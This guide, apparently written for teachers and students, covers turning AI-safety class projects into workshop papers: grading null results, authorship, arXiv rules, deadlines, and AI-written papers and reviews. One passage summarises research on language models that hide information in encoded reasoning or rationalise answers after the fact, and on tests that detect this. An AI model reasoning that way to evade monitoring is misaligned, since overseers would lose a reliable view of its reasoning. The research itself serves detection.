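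Under AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI alignment project evaluation criteria*, a project with negative results can earn the top score of 5 for relevance to safety if it fills a gap in existing work or has a strong theory of change. This score depends on why the question mattered, which the group decided before it had any results.

A teacher can go further and award some marks before the results exist:

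| What earns marks | Marks | When the teacher decides |
|---|---|---|
| A clear question, the smallest effect that would matter, and a sample size to match | 30 | At the meeting after the pilot |
| A known effect reproduced with the same code, and the controls in the proposal | 30 | From the methods section, before reading the results |
| Claims that go no further than the data | 25 | From the full paper |
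| Writing, code and a record of what failed | 15 | From the full paper |

These weights are only a suggestion, but it is important that 60 marks don't depend on the outcome and the other 40 don't reward a positive one. Teachers who borrow Princeton's proposal template would also need to add a line for the sample size and the smallest effect that would matter.

This policy can also excuse weak work. A group that never got its code running can call the outcome a null result and claim the marks for honesty, and a group that knows a null result won't lower its mark has less reason to keep debugging. Giving a large share of the marks for reproducing a known effect prevents most of this. A group that fails to reproduce the effect can still pass by documenting what went wrong, but it can't get a high mark. Groups with positive results should lose the same marks for missing controls, or the scheme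 will favour null results.

Students could also pick a question whose answer is almost certainly no. The teacher can prevent this by rejecting proposals whose results would be worth reporting only if the answer were yes.

### Workshops that invite negative results

I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) is a workshop series on promising ideas that didn't work. Its 2026 edition, on the limitations of language models, took place on 27 April at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro (ICLR, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, 2026). The organisers asked for papers of up to four pages that stated a problem precisely, described a solution from earlier literature, reported the negative outcome with numbers and error bars, and investigated why the solution failed. They welcomed first-time authors and offered everyone a non-archival option. The deadline was 31 January, about eight weeks after Harvard's students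 handed in their papers.

Class projects have the most trouble supplying the reason for failure. If the set-up is broken, the group can only investigate its own code, and if it ran too few trials, it doesn't yet know that anything failed. A replication fits the call well if it reproduces the original effect and then finds where the effect stops. The workshop also took "tiny papers" of up to two pages, which only had to present a challenge and describe the outcome, so they suit a group that can't explain its result.

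The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP covers natural language processing, including language models. Its 2026 edition meets in late October, and submissions closed on 1 June, a few weeks after a spring semester ends. Papers can be up to four pages long. The non-archival option is only for abstracts of work published elsewhere, so a new class project would presumably be archival. The ACL Anthology lists 118 papers from the workshop's first six years, between 15 and 26 a year.

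The negative results that the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP lists on its site as valuable also include a gain that turned out to come from random initialisation, a success that doesn't carry over to other data, and a trivial baseline that casts doubt on a leading system. A class project could produce any of these. In 2026 the organisers planned to let researchers with accepted papers nominate the original positive work for a joint discussion, so students may have to defend a failed replication in front of the people who reported the effect.

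Public evidence on how reviewers treat null results consists mostly of instructions. ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines* tell reviewers to judge rigour, novelty and significance, clarity, and fit with the theme, and to assess how well a paper investigates its negative outcome. Reviewers can also nominate papers for the Entropic Award, for the most surprising negative result, or the Didactic Award, for the best-explained one. How they score papers in practice is unknown. Because novelty is a criterion, a null result that everyone expected will probably be harder to get accepted than a well-tested failure of a method that people use.

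## Deciding who is an author

A course report lists everyone in the group because they submit it together. A workshop paper that grows out of it needs its own author list, since by then some members may have stopped working on the project and new people may have joined. The best time to agree on authorship is the first weeks, before anyone has done enough work to feel cheated by the decision.

### What the rules require

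Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML mostly regulate the submission and let authors decide how much work earns authorship. NeurIPS requires every author to have an active OpenReview profile, with current affiliations and publications, by the abstract deadline, because the organisers use the profiles to find conflicts of interest. A neglected profile can lead to desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper before any reviewer sees it. Student groups can easily miss this deadline because OpenReview may take up to two weeks to approve a profile created without an institutional email address, and a member who has graduated may no longer have one.

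arXiv makes the person who uploads a paper confirm that all its authors have consented. It doesn't define how much work makes somebody an author either.

The best-known definition comes from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks every author to meet four criteria, and journals in many other fields have adopted them:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
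- drafting the paper, or revising it critically for important intellectual content
- approving the version that will appear
- agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, including for resolving questions about its accuracy or integrity

Anyone who meets only some of these criteria belongs in the acknowledgements. The committee adds that raising money, general supervision of a research group and administrative help don't earn authorship by themselves. It also warns against using the criteria to exclude people. Someone who did substantial work on the experiments must get the chance to revise and approve the draft, so a group can't disqualify a teammate by not sending them the paper.

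Some universities have similar rules. Harvard Medical School's guidelines require a substantial, direct, intellectual contribution from each author, reject honorary authorship, and advise teams to discuss authorship early. They were written for medical researchers and don't govern a computer science course, but a teacher could borrow them.

CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, is a standard list of 14 roles, such as software, formal analysis, supervision and funding acquisition, that a paper can use to show who did what. It doesn't determine who is an author, and a person can hold a CRediT role without meeting the ICMJE criteria.

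### What the order of names means

In most machine-learning papers, the first author did most of the work and the last author supervised it. The other authors appear between them, roughly in descending order of contribution. A star marks people who contributed equally, usually the first two or three. Papers in theoretical computer science often list authors alphabetically.

Under this custom, a lab head who funded the work and gave occasional advice often appears last, although neither contribution is enough for authorship under the ICMJE criteria used in medicine. The custom also fits student groups badly. Four students who shared the work equally still have to put one name first, and other papers will cite them by that name. If they have no supervisor, readers may assume that the last student listed supervised the work. A group can draw lots to settle the order and explain this in a footnote.

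### People whom only a course produces

Groups usually keep a teammate who did little on the author list, because leaving out a classmate is unpleasant and an extra name seems harmless. Under the ICMJE criteria, this person belongs in the acknowledgements. One argument against being strict is that group members are bad at judging each other's work. The member who wrote the code can see who else changed it, but can't see how many afternoons somebody spent reading model outputs. It is fairer to judge people by whether they did the tasks they agreed to, and the group should offer a real task before it leaves anyone out.

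A student who stops working on the project when term ends is normally still an author, perhaps further down the list, as long as the paper still depends on their work. They can't vouch for experiments that the others ran later. A contribution statement can show who did what, but the student still has to read and approve the final version. If they don't answer their email, the others can't claim to have their consent.

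A teaching fellow who proposed the idea is usually thanked rather than listed as an author, since suggesting topics is part of the job. But conception counts towards authorship under the ICMJE criteria, and beginners find choosing a good question the hardest part, so it matters how much of the study the fellow worked out. A fellow who supplied the claim, the measurement and the comparison has designed much of the study and should get the chance to revise the draft. Putting a topic on a public list contributes much less. If an idea alone earned authorship, Rinberg would have a claim on every Harvard project that came from his list, and so might the researchers who suggested topics to him and never met the students.

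An outside researcher who made a useful suggestion usually gets an acknowledgement. The group should ask first, because being named there can look like an endorsement. An acknowledgement can be unfair, though, since one sentence in an email may matter more than a week of programming. In the introspection project, for example, the control question overturned the project's first claim. If an outsider's suggestion changes a paper that much, the group should invite them to work on the draft and take responsibility for it, and let them decide whether to accept.

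An instructor who only paid for computing is thanked for the funding, not listed as an author. In some laboratories whoever pays is the last author, but that person normally directs the research as well. Harvard's $500 per project was a course expense, and providing it did not involve designing the research.

A friend who joins after term becomes an author by doing a substantial part of the new work. Author order should reflect contributions to the paper the group is submitting, though the original members may resent seeing a newcomer listed ahead of someone who spent the whole term on the project. An early member whose experiments are still in the paper will have contributed a lot to it.

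One page, which each member signs when the group hands in its proposal, can cover all six cases:

| Person | What to write down at the start |
|---|---|
| Teammate who did little | Each member's task and its date, and who decides if the task isn't finished |
| Student who stops | An email address that will outlast the degree, and whether the others may continue |
| Teaching fellow | Thanks for advice given as part of the job, and no discussion of authorship until grades are final |
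| Outside researcher | Whether they want to be an author, and what they would do for it |
| Instructor who paid | The wording of the thanks, and that payment gives no claim to authorship |
| Friend who joins later | That all current authors must agree, and that the friend takes on a named task |

The group should look at the page again when it hands in the report and before each submission.

### A worked example

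Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev test whether a published result about hints in prompts also holds for another company's model. They found the question on the course's list of topics, which a teaching fellow wrote. Ana writes the code and runs the experiment. Ben designs the hints and reads 300 answers by hand. Carla does the statistics and the figures. Dev writes two paragraphs on earlier research and misses most meetings. The fellow meets the group three times. Their mentor, a researcher at another university, comments on two drafts and proposes a control condition that halves the effect they had measured.

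The course report names the four students and thanks the other two. After term, Carla starts a job and stops working on the project. Ana and Ben repeat the experiment on another model and cut the paper to four pages.

Ana and Ben are listed first on the workshop paper, with stars, and Carla is third. She reads the final version and approves it by email. The mentor is the last author, having shaped the design, revised the text and agreed to answer for the result. The fellow is thanked but not listed as an author, because the list gave only a topic and the students chose the measurement.

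Dev's case is less clear. His paragraphs count as drafting, but he had no part in the design or the data. Ana and Ben offer him two weeks to score the new model's answers by hand, which would be a real contribution to the data. If he does it and approves the paper, he becomes the fourth author. If he doesn't, they thank him in the acknowledgments for the literature review, if he agrees.

A contribution statement in CRediT's terms might read: "Ana: software, investigation, writing. Ben: methodology, investigation, writing. Carla: formal analysis, visualisation, review and editing. Mentor: methodology, supervision, review and editing." The statement would identify the authors, so they leave it out of the anonymous copy and add it after acceptance.

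The grades are final by spring, so a fellow who spends the spring helping the students redesign the study for a full conference paper can become an author of that paper.

### Consent and grades

A group shouldn't submit its coursework unless every author agrees. arXiv requires this for preprints, and whoever submits to a workshop is also speaking for the others. United States copyright law offers less protection, because co-authors own a joint work together and each can generally allow somebody to publish it without asking the rest.

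Staff also need permission to publish students' work, because students normally own the copyright in their coursework and American universities generally need a student's written consent before releasing graded work under the student's name. A teacher who plans a public page of projects should ask for this consent separately and let students decline or remain anonymous without penalty.

Requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto. A student embarrassed by a weak result could stop three others from improving it. The signed page can prevent this by letting any member withdraw and letting the others continue if they replace that member's text, code and data.

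A grade shouldn't depend on whether the group submits its paper, whether a workshop accepts it, or whether the students add a staff member to the author list. The University of Amsterdam gave a 5% bonus for submitting to an outside challenge, so a student who preferred not to publish had to give up marks or go along with the group. Giving the same bonus for a paper that meets the venue's requirements, submitted or not, would keep most of the incentive.

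A supervisor's claim to authorship is weaker if they also grade the students. Students can't easily refuse to share authorship with a teaching fellow who will grade their paper, so their agreement means little before grades are final. A fellow who expects to be an author also has a reason to grade that group generously. But fellows are often doctoral students who need publications, and barring them from authorship altogether would deny them credit for real research. A course can let a fellow join a project as a co-author at any point, as long as someone else takes over the grading and tells the students that they are free to say no.

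### How two Harvard papers credited people

The first version of the introspection paper listed three Harvard students as authors, in the order Hahami, Jain and Sinha. The revision, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), lists five. It puts Sinha before Jain and adds Josh Kaplan, also of Harvard College, and Jon Hahami of the University of Chicago. The revision includes new experiments but has no contribution statement or other explanation of the authorship changes. Two sentences on who ran which experiments would have told readers what the new authors did.

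The other paper began, at least on Harvard's list, as "House, G.P.T.". It has eight members, while the other nine final projects whose members Harvard names have between one and four. In February 2026 the same eight people, in the same order, posted a preprint, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026). They look for ways to tell when a model's written reasoning is useless for monitoring it, and they distinguish three faults: a model may settle on its answer first and then write a justification, hide information in a code, or do its real computation internally while writing irrelevant text.

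Their tests alter the written reasoning and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The simplest one removes the reasoning altogether:

N = (ln p₀ − ln p₁) / −(ln p₀ + ln p₁)

Here p₀ is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and p₁ the probability without it. If the answer falls from 90% to 10%, N is about 0.91, so the model needed its reasoning. If the probability doesn't change, N is 0. One of the other two tests rewords the reasoning, which should break a code, and the other replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle.

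To check the tests, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained versions of OLMo 3 7B Think, an open model, to show each fault. They also included a healthy version for comparison and used three kinds of puzzle, which made twelve combinations. Each test generally detected its intended fault, though the signal from rewording faded later in training. Some of the retrained models also became much worse at the puzzles, and one scored only 11% on date arithmetic by the end. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the unexpected values.

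The preprint's author list follows machine-learning custom. The first four names have unexplained stars, and the last author, Edward James Young, is the corresponding author. Only the first author, Manqing Liu, lists a Harvard affiliation. The next three are at ERA (a Cambridge-based AI safety fellowship, where David Williams-King is a research manager), Imperial College London and McGill University. The last four are at Geodesic Research, also in Cambridge.

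The line of research is older than the course, which began in September 2025. All four Geodesic researchers co-wrote a June 2025 preprint, cited by Liu and colleagues, on how models learn to hide information in their reasoning. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025), one of the four, Puria Radmard, was already co-leading a team on whether chain-of-thought reasoning is faithful. In *What can Wittgenstein teach us about LLM safety research*, Liu describes designing the tests with collaborators at Geodesic during 2025, but gives no starting date and doesn't mention the course.

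None of this shows when the project began or which of the eight were taking the course. It may have started outside the course and then also served as coursework, or Liu may have proposed it for the course and brought in collaborators. Either way, the project isn't good evidence of what a class group can produce alone in four weeks. A teacher who allows such projects should ask students to state in the proposal what already exists, who else is working on it and which part they will do for credit.

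Barak and Rinberg taught the course, but neither is an author of either preprint.

### AI assistance

ICMJE and arXiv don't allow an AI system to be listed as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. A language model can't approve a final version, consent to publication or investigate an error that a reader reports a year later. The people listed as authors are therefore responsible for everything in the paper, including any text a model wrote.

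ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model, on the principle that a paper must acknowledge all contributions to the research. NeurIPS (2025) instead told authors to describe language models in the experimental section when the models were an important part of the method. Both Harvard papers do this. Hahami and colleagues explain that a language model wrote many of the example sentences for their abstract concepts. Liu and colleagues name the OpenAI model that did the rewording and report that a Google model gave similar scores.

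Some venues also limit AI writing. For its position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, NeurIPS (2026) required "substantially human-written" papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs worried that AI-generated text can depart from what the authors meant. A group that relied on AI all term, as Harvard encouraged, can't work out in January which paragraphs it wrote itself. A shared file that records the date, tool, purpose and person who checked the output for each use of AI takes a minute per entry and provides the information needed for any of these rules.

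References need the most checking. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, criticizes NeurIPS for its response to made-up references in accepted papers. NeurIPS had argued that even if 1.1% of papers contained incorrect references because of language models, their content wasn't necessarily invalid. An author might, for example, have asked a model to format a half-remembered citation. That is a fair point about a single garbled entry, but a reader who can't find a cited paper can't tell whether the authors made a formatting mistake or never read it.

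Another Harvard project suggests that checking whether a source exists isn't enough. The students had five language models draft legal complaints like those that people without lawyers file. Depending on the model, between 5% and over 30% of the case law was invented, and in most instances the models cited cases for claims that the cases didn't support. Students who ask a model for related work in machine learning face the same two risks, though the field is different. With several authors, each may assume that somebody else has checked, so the group should assign every reference to one member, who opens the source and finds the passage that supports the claim.

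## Submitting to a workshop and passing its review

Once the authors have agreed to submit, they need a deadline they can meet. Each workshop sets its own, but many adopt the dates the conferences suggest.

### The calendar

For 2026 workshops, ICLR suggested a paper submission date of 30 January, ICML 24 April and NeurIPS 29 August. These dates change little from year to year. ICLR has suggested 1 February for 2027, and NeurIPS suggested 22 August for 2025.

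| Conference | Papers due (suggested) | Decisions by | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 30 January 2026 | 1 March | Late April |
| ICML 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 15 May | July |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 29 September | 11–13 December |
| ICLR 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 26 February | Late April |

The next table lists these dates next to the end dates of five terms. The first end date is the day Harvard's students handed in their papers, and the other four are typical.

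| Course and last day | Next conference | Weeks until papers are due | The one after | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn semester, 3 December 2025 | ICLR 2026 | 8 | ICML 2026 | 20 |
| Autumn quarter, 12 December 2025 | ICLR 2026 | 7 | ICML 2026 | 19 |
| Winter quarter, 20 March 2026 | ICML 2026 | 5 | NeurIPS 2026 | 23 |
| Spring semester, 8 May 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | 16 | ICLR 2027 | 38 |
| Spring quarter, 12 June 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | 11 | ICLR 2027 | 33 |

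ICLR is the natural target after an autumn course, but exams and the winter holidays take up a good part of the eight weeks. A spring course ends a couple of weeks too late for ICML. Its students have all summer to prepare for NeurIPS, but by June they may be in different cities with full-time internships. An autumn group that would have to rush for ICLR is probably better off waiting for ICML, when its members are still on campus.

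Groups also find out late which workshops exist. ICLR (2026) published its list on 13 January, 17 days before the suggested deadline, and ICML published its list 18 days before. NeurIPS notified the organisers of accepted workshops on 11 July, which left seven weeks before the deadline. An autumn group should therefore have a general four-page draft by early January and adapt it when the list appears. Its members also need OpenReview accounts by then, which are easiest to open when the group hands in its proposal.

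Some workshops set later dates. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 took papers until 8 May, two weeks after the conference's own date, and announced decisions on 12 June, four weeks after the conference's. In its *Call for Papers*, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, set a deadline of 17 July, ten weeks after a typical spring semester ends.

A rejected paper can be submitted to the next conference. The time between one conference's last date for decisions and the next one's suggested deadline was almost eight weeks from ICLR to ICML, 15 weeks from ICML to NeurIPS, and nearly 18 weeks from NeurIPS to the next ICLR. The group should agree in advance how many times it will submit, because repeated attempts could keep its members on a small project for a year.

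### The work left after term

A graded report usually needs four more things before it is ready for reviewers, which should take about 50 hours in total.

Missing controls are the first priority because they can change the claim. Running them might take 20 hours. The introspection group at Harvard published its control question in March. If it had run the control in December or January, it could have submitted the corrected claim to ICLR.

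The related work section needs about ten more hours, because the group last searched the literature when it wrote its proposal, and other researchers may have published the same experiment since then. Forum posts also count as prior work, as the introspection group found.

Preparing anonymous code might take five hours. ICML told authors at its main conference not to link to repositories that reveal who they are, and to submit the code itself or an anonymised copy. Workshops with anonymous review usually expect the same. A repository's history records who made each change, and file paths often contain a username, so deleting the names from the front page isn't enough. The safest method is to copy the final files into a new, empty repository. The group should also search online for the paper's title, as a course website may show it next to the students' names.

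The group spends the last 15 hours cutting and rewriting. To turn a ten-page report into a good four-page paper, it should keep one claim, the figure that supports it, the controls and the main limitation, and move the rest to an appendix, rather than shorten every paragraph. For "Moral Choice and Collective Reasoning", that would mean submitting only the debate experiment. Somebody outside the group should then read the abstract and repeat the claim in their own words.

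Two students who each work five hours a week would need five weeks to finish this work. But nobody has to do it once the grades are in, when the students have new courses and the teaching fellows may have new jobs. In practice, the one or two members who care most do it, often with no supervisor. A department can give them credit for an independent study the following term, which also gives them a supervisor with a reason to meet them. The instructor could instead offer to read any draft once if it arrives by a fixed date in January, which would take less time. If five of 19 groups send drafts and each takes two hours to read, the instructor spends ten hours. Groups should also ask for money for the remaining runs before the course budget closes.

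### Choosing a workshop

Topic matters most in choosing a workshop, and a suitable workshop may not mention safety in its title. In the NeurIPS list for 2026, the Harvard poisoning project would suit "Foundations of Language Model Security" in Paris, and a test of whether one model can reliably grade another would suit "Can We Trust the Judge?" in Atlanta. The introspection paper belongs at "Interpretability as a Science" in Sydney. Sydney would cost a student from Massachusetts far more to attend, so a group without travel money may prefer a closer workshop that fits slightly less well.

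A workshop series can change its topic between editions. I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which invites negative results, took papers on language models at ICLR in 2026, but its NeurIPS edition in December is about AI in biology. The best way to check whether a project fits is to read three papers that the workshop accepted last time, or, for a new workshop, recent papers by its organisers. If the project would seem out of place among them, the group should choose another workshop.

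The next things to check are the page limit and the workshop's rules on publication. The Actionable Interpretability workshop took only unpublished work in its ordinary track, a stricter rule than the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's. A group that wants to submit the same work to two places has to check both sets of rules. BlackboxNLP allows authors to submit a proceedings paper to a second venue at the same time, but tells them to check that venue's policy first. It also has a special track, with a six-page limit, for papers that reproduce established interpretability results. This track suits a replication with an extension better than most calls do.

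Workshops also have different rules on AI-written text. In 2026, ICLR recommended that its workshops follow the main conference's policy on language models. For 2027, ICLR is asking any workshop that allows AI as a primary author or reviewer to say so in its proposal, and will give organisers tools to flag AI-generated papers and reviews. Some workshops reject AI-written papers but allow help with editing or code. A group should check its workshop's rule before it starts rewriting, since it may otherwise have to redo 15 hours of work in the last weekend.

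### When a blog post or a preprint serves better

A forum post suits a result that other people need quickly or that fits on one page, such as a failed replication or a control that somebody else left out. Godet got the objection to his localisation test from readers' comments, without waiting for a deadline. Workshop reviewers might have raised it too, but probably weeks later and perhaps with no chance for him to reply. However, a post may get no comments.

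A preprint is better for a longer paper that other researchers will want to cite, because it has a stable reference and room for all the details. A group can also post one and submit a shorter version to a workshop that allows it. But arXiv is harder for students to use than it was a year ago, and its moderators may decline papers without original or substantive research, a category for which its policy gives course projects as an example. A replication with a real extension should still qualify if the group writes it as a research paper, without a cover page or a description of the assignment.

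A preprint is also hard to take back, because arXiv keeps announced papers on the record and considers removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. Authors can post a corrected version, as the introspection group did, but readers can still open the first one. A group that isn't sure of its result is better off posting it on a web page, which it can edit or delete.

### arXiv's rules for first-time authors

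Until 21 January 2026, a university email address was often enough for a student to submit a first paper to arXiv. Since then, first-time submitters have needed an *endorsement*, in which an established arXiv author in the same field confirms that they belong there. Only the person who uploads the paper needs one, so a group can have a member or co-author who has already submitted in that field upload it.

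If nobody qualifies, the student starts a submission, and arXiv emails them a code to give to an endorser. A link at the bottom of each arXiv abstract shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. Endorsers must have submitted enough papers in the field between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks them to know the student or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the field, but not to verify the results. It discourages students from sending the request to many strangers.

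The obvious endorser for a class project is an instructor who publishes in the area. An instructor from law or philosophy may not qualify, and should find a colleague who does before the end of term. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page for mathematicians, automatic endorsement is also possible for someone who has an institutional email address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Students in other fields should check whether the same applies to them.

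Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years.

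The limit hardly affects a student with one paper, but it does affect a teacher who offers to upload everyone's. The Insider reports that a paper counts only against the person who uploads it, and that papers arXiv rejects also count. At two a month, a teacher would need ten months to upload 19 papers, so each group should upload its own.

The penalty for careless AI use is much harsher. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left in the text. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives the example of a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers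 from the experiments.

arXiv typically holds all the authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. In a group of four, one student's unchecked bibliography could therefore suspend the other three just as they apply for doctoral programmes. The effects can also outlast the year. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who speaks for arXiv on the policy, told Times Higher Education that suspended authors must afterwards get papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue first. Sigurðsson described this as a condition in some cases, which typically ends after three such papers. A non-archival workshop might not count, since he spoke of journals and conferences.

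### What review looked like at one workshop in 2026

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has published unusually detailed figures about its submissions. After the third edition, at ICML 2026, its program chairs, who choose the papers, analysed the submissions to all three.

| Edition | Submissions |
|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 |
| ICML 2026 | 801 |

The last increase in submissions took seven months. The chairs attribute much of the growth to an expanding field and think AI tools that make papers easier to produce probably played a significant role, but they didn't try to separate the two effects. Single-author submissions rose from about 13 in 2024 (about 9% of the total) to about 190 in 2026 (24%), which accounts for roughly a quarter of the overall increase. The share of papers whose first author was also first author on another submission rose from 6% to 19%,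 and one person was first author on six.

The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review. They used one automated screen to find abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and another to find references that didn't exist. A chair then read every flagged paper, and the chairs rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or blatantly invented citations. If each of the remaining 742 papers had received the three reviews that NeurIPS recommends, and no reviewer had read more than three papers, the workshop would have needed at least 742 reviewers.

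The venue had room for about 200 posters, so the chairs accepted some good papers as virtual posters instead of rejecting them. A student with a virtual poster still gets reviews and an acceptance, but misses the day among researchers, which may be the best reason to go. A group can ask before submitting how many papers the workshop presents in person.

The chairs estimated how much of the text was AI-generated using Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for patterns typical of language models. They split each paper into chunks and flagged those that scored above 0.75. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Rejected papers had the most flagged text, with the other accepted papers in between. Papers by solo authors and by people with several submissions also tended to have more flagged text.

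Pangram measures how a text reads, so its scores can't show who did the research. A student who ran every experiment and had a model polish the English could score high, and one who had an agent do all the work and then rewrote the paper by hand could score low. Desk-rejected papers were bound to score high because the chairs used Pangram to pick papers for possible rejection before review. Reviewers may also have marked papers down because the prose sounded like a chatbot, so for the papers that reached them, we can't tell from the data whether weak research or irritating prose was the reason.

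Workshop chairs are experts in the subject, yet they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claim. A group can avoid this by writing its own abstract and building it around the one claim, measurement and comparison from its proposal.

### When the reviewers use AI too

In 2024, almost every review read as human-written. By 2026, the detector flagged at least one chunk in half the reviews and every chunk in 17% of them. Reviews are typically only a few chunks long, so a single flagged passage can change a review's score a lot. The half with at least one flagged chunk could easily include reviews by people who used a model only to tidy up a paragraph.

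The chairs then looked at the papers and reviews that Pangram classified with confidence. Among heavily AI-generated papers, the average recommendation was 3.82 in AI-generated reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. AI reviewers might have received better papers, so the chairs also compared reviews of the same paper. On the 24 heavily AI-generated papers with at least one review of each kind, recommendations in the AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points higher on average.

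The paired comparison controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a language model may be in a hurry, and hurried reviewers may be more generous. The sample is also small, at 24 papers. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that an author and a reviewer who have both barely read a paper can agree that it is good. For students who wrote every word themselves, the more immediate problem is that an AI-generated review may contain little useful criticism. If a review could apply to any paper in the field, the group should ask its instructor or a fellow student for a proper one.

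### A paper that a machine wrote

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested workshop review by submitting three AI-generated papers to the I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop at ICLR 2025. Its system, The AI Scientist, generated the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. People supplied the broad topic and chose which three papers to submit. The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test. They told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

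Sakana says one of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. The paper reported that a method for helping neural networks combine what they had learned didn't work, and the workshop asks for negative results like this. Sakana withdrew the paper after review, as agreed in advance. The company also found citation mistakes in its papers and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

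The test involved one workshop and three papers that people had selected, so it can't show how often this would happen. But AI systems have improved a lot since then, and a similar test in 2026 would probably succeed more easily. The original test also weakens the assumption behind many applications that an accepted paper shows its authors can do research. Acceptance shows that a few reviewers found the paper relevant to the workshop, reasonably clear and worth a poster, and it may show less if any of them used a language model.

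Anyone reading a student's application can get better evidence than a workshop acceptance by asking about the project for ten minutes. A student who did the work can explain why the group chose its baseline, what broke and which result they trust least. A spotlight is also better evidence than an ordinary acceptance, because fewer papers get one.

### What venues are trying

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that also accepts papers all year, has seen its single-author submissions rise 13-fold in one year. It is introducing a yearly budget for each author. A paper uses up a share of every author's budget, and the share falls as the number of authors rises:

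cost to each author of a paper with k authors = 1/N_k

TMLR lets an author who always works alone submit two papers a year, and one who always writes with eight others submit nine. Someone with one solo paper could add four nine-author papers, since 1/2 + 4/9 is just under the limit of one. Active reviewers and editors get double the limit.

The rule doesn't reward people for adding each other's names to their papers. Nine people working alone can submit 18 papers, but only nine if they all sign every paper. The rule still gives authors a small reason to add names that don't belong, because listing a friend who never submits anything saves some budget. Students with one project won't run out of budget, but a professor who signs the papers of many student groups could, and TMLR allows a submission only if every author has enough left. arXiv's limit is easier to get around, because co-authors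 can take turns uploading.

The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop instead suggest publishing every submission, including the rejected ones, with its authors' names after anonymous review, as ICLR already does at its main conference. People who submit papers they haven't read would then have a public record of doing so. There is some evidence that they would mind. When the chairs asked people who had submitted heavily AI-generated abstracts for permission to show the abstracts as examples, nearly all refused.

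Publication would also expose honest beginners, since a student's rejected first paper would be online under their name, perhaps next to a harsh review. The chairs mention publishing the results of automated checks too, such as AI-detection scores, which would be worse for students who write in a second language and use a model to correct their English. If more workshops adopt the idea, teachers should tell groups before they submit, and any member who objects should be able to withdraw.

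Bans and desk rejections penalize authors who leave obvious evidence. arXiv's suspension is the harshest example, while ACL and the NeurIPS position paper track now desk-reject papers for invented citations or for breaking the rules on AI writing. An invented reference is easy to confirm, so penalties based on one are less likely to fall on innocent authors than penalties based on a detector score. But a careful author can remove the evidence and submit the same empty paper. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools go out of date quickly because AI tools change and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

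These remedies address different problems, so a venue could combine them. Quotas limit people who submit many papers, but they would have stopped few of the workshop's roughly 190 solo papers if most of their authors had sent only one. Publishing names could deter those authors, but it would also hurt beginners somewhat. A ban on invented references is the easiest remedy for a workshop to adopt first, and a class group that has opened every source it cites has no reason to worry about it.

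## Whether the papers are useful, or too many and too thin

Submission limits ration reviewers and poster space, so it matters whether class papers are worth the room they take up. The answer depends on whose benefit you count. Students learn from a project, a paper may help them get a job or a doctoral place, and other researchers may gain a result they can use. Arguments about class papers often treat these benefits as one, but a project can deliver one without the others. For example, students can learn to run a control while producing a paper that no researcher reads, and a weak paper can still impress an admissions committee.

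### What would count as evidence

A course would have to test its students before and after to show that they learned to do research. For example, it could give them a short paper with a missing control in the first week and another in the last, and ask each time which experiment they would run next. Courses mostly ask students how much they think they learned instead. Tan and colleagues report that 19 of the 35 Shibaura students answered such a survey. Sixteen of the 19 said they had at least somewhat learned to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they hadn't learned it at all. This is encouraging, but the students who didn't answer may have felt differently. Every group also wrote a report, so we can't tell from the survey whether writing it helped. Testing whether submitting a paper teaches students anything more is even harder, because a course would have to compare groups that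 submitted with equally good groups that stopped at the report.

To find out whether a paper helps a student's career, someone would have to compare students who are alike except that some have a paper. A large workshop could do this fairly easily. Papers that score just above and just below the line for acceptance are about equally good, so the organisers could ask both groups of authors two years later what they are doing. If the two groups had done equally well, acceptance itself did little for their careers. Nobody seems to have tried this, and without a comparison any programme that attracts strong students will look as if it helped them.

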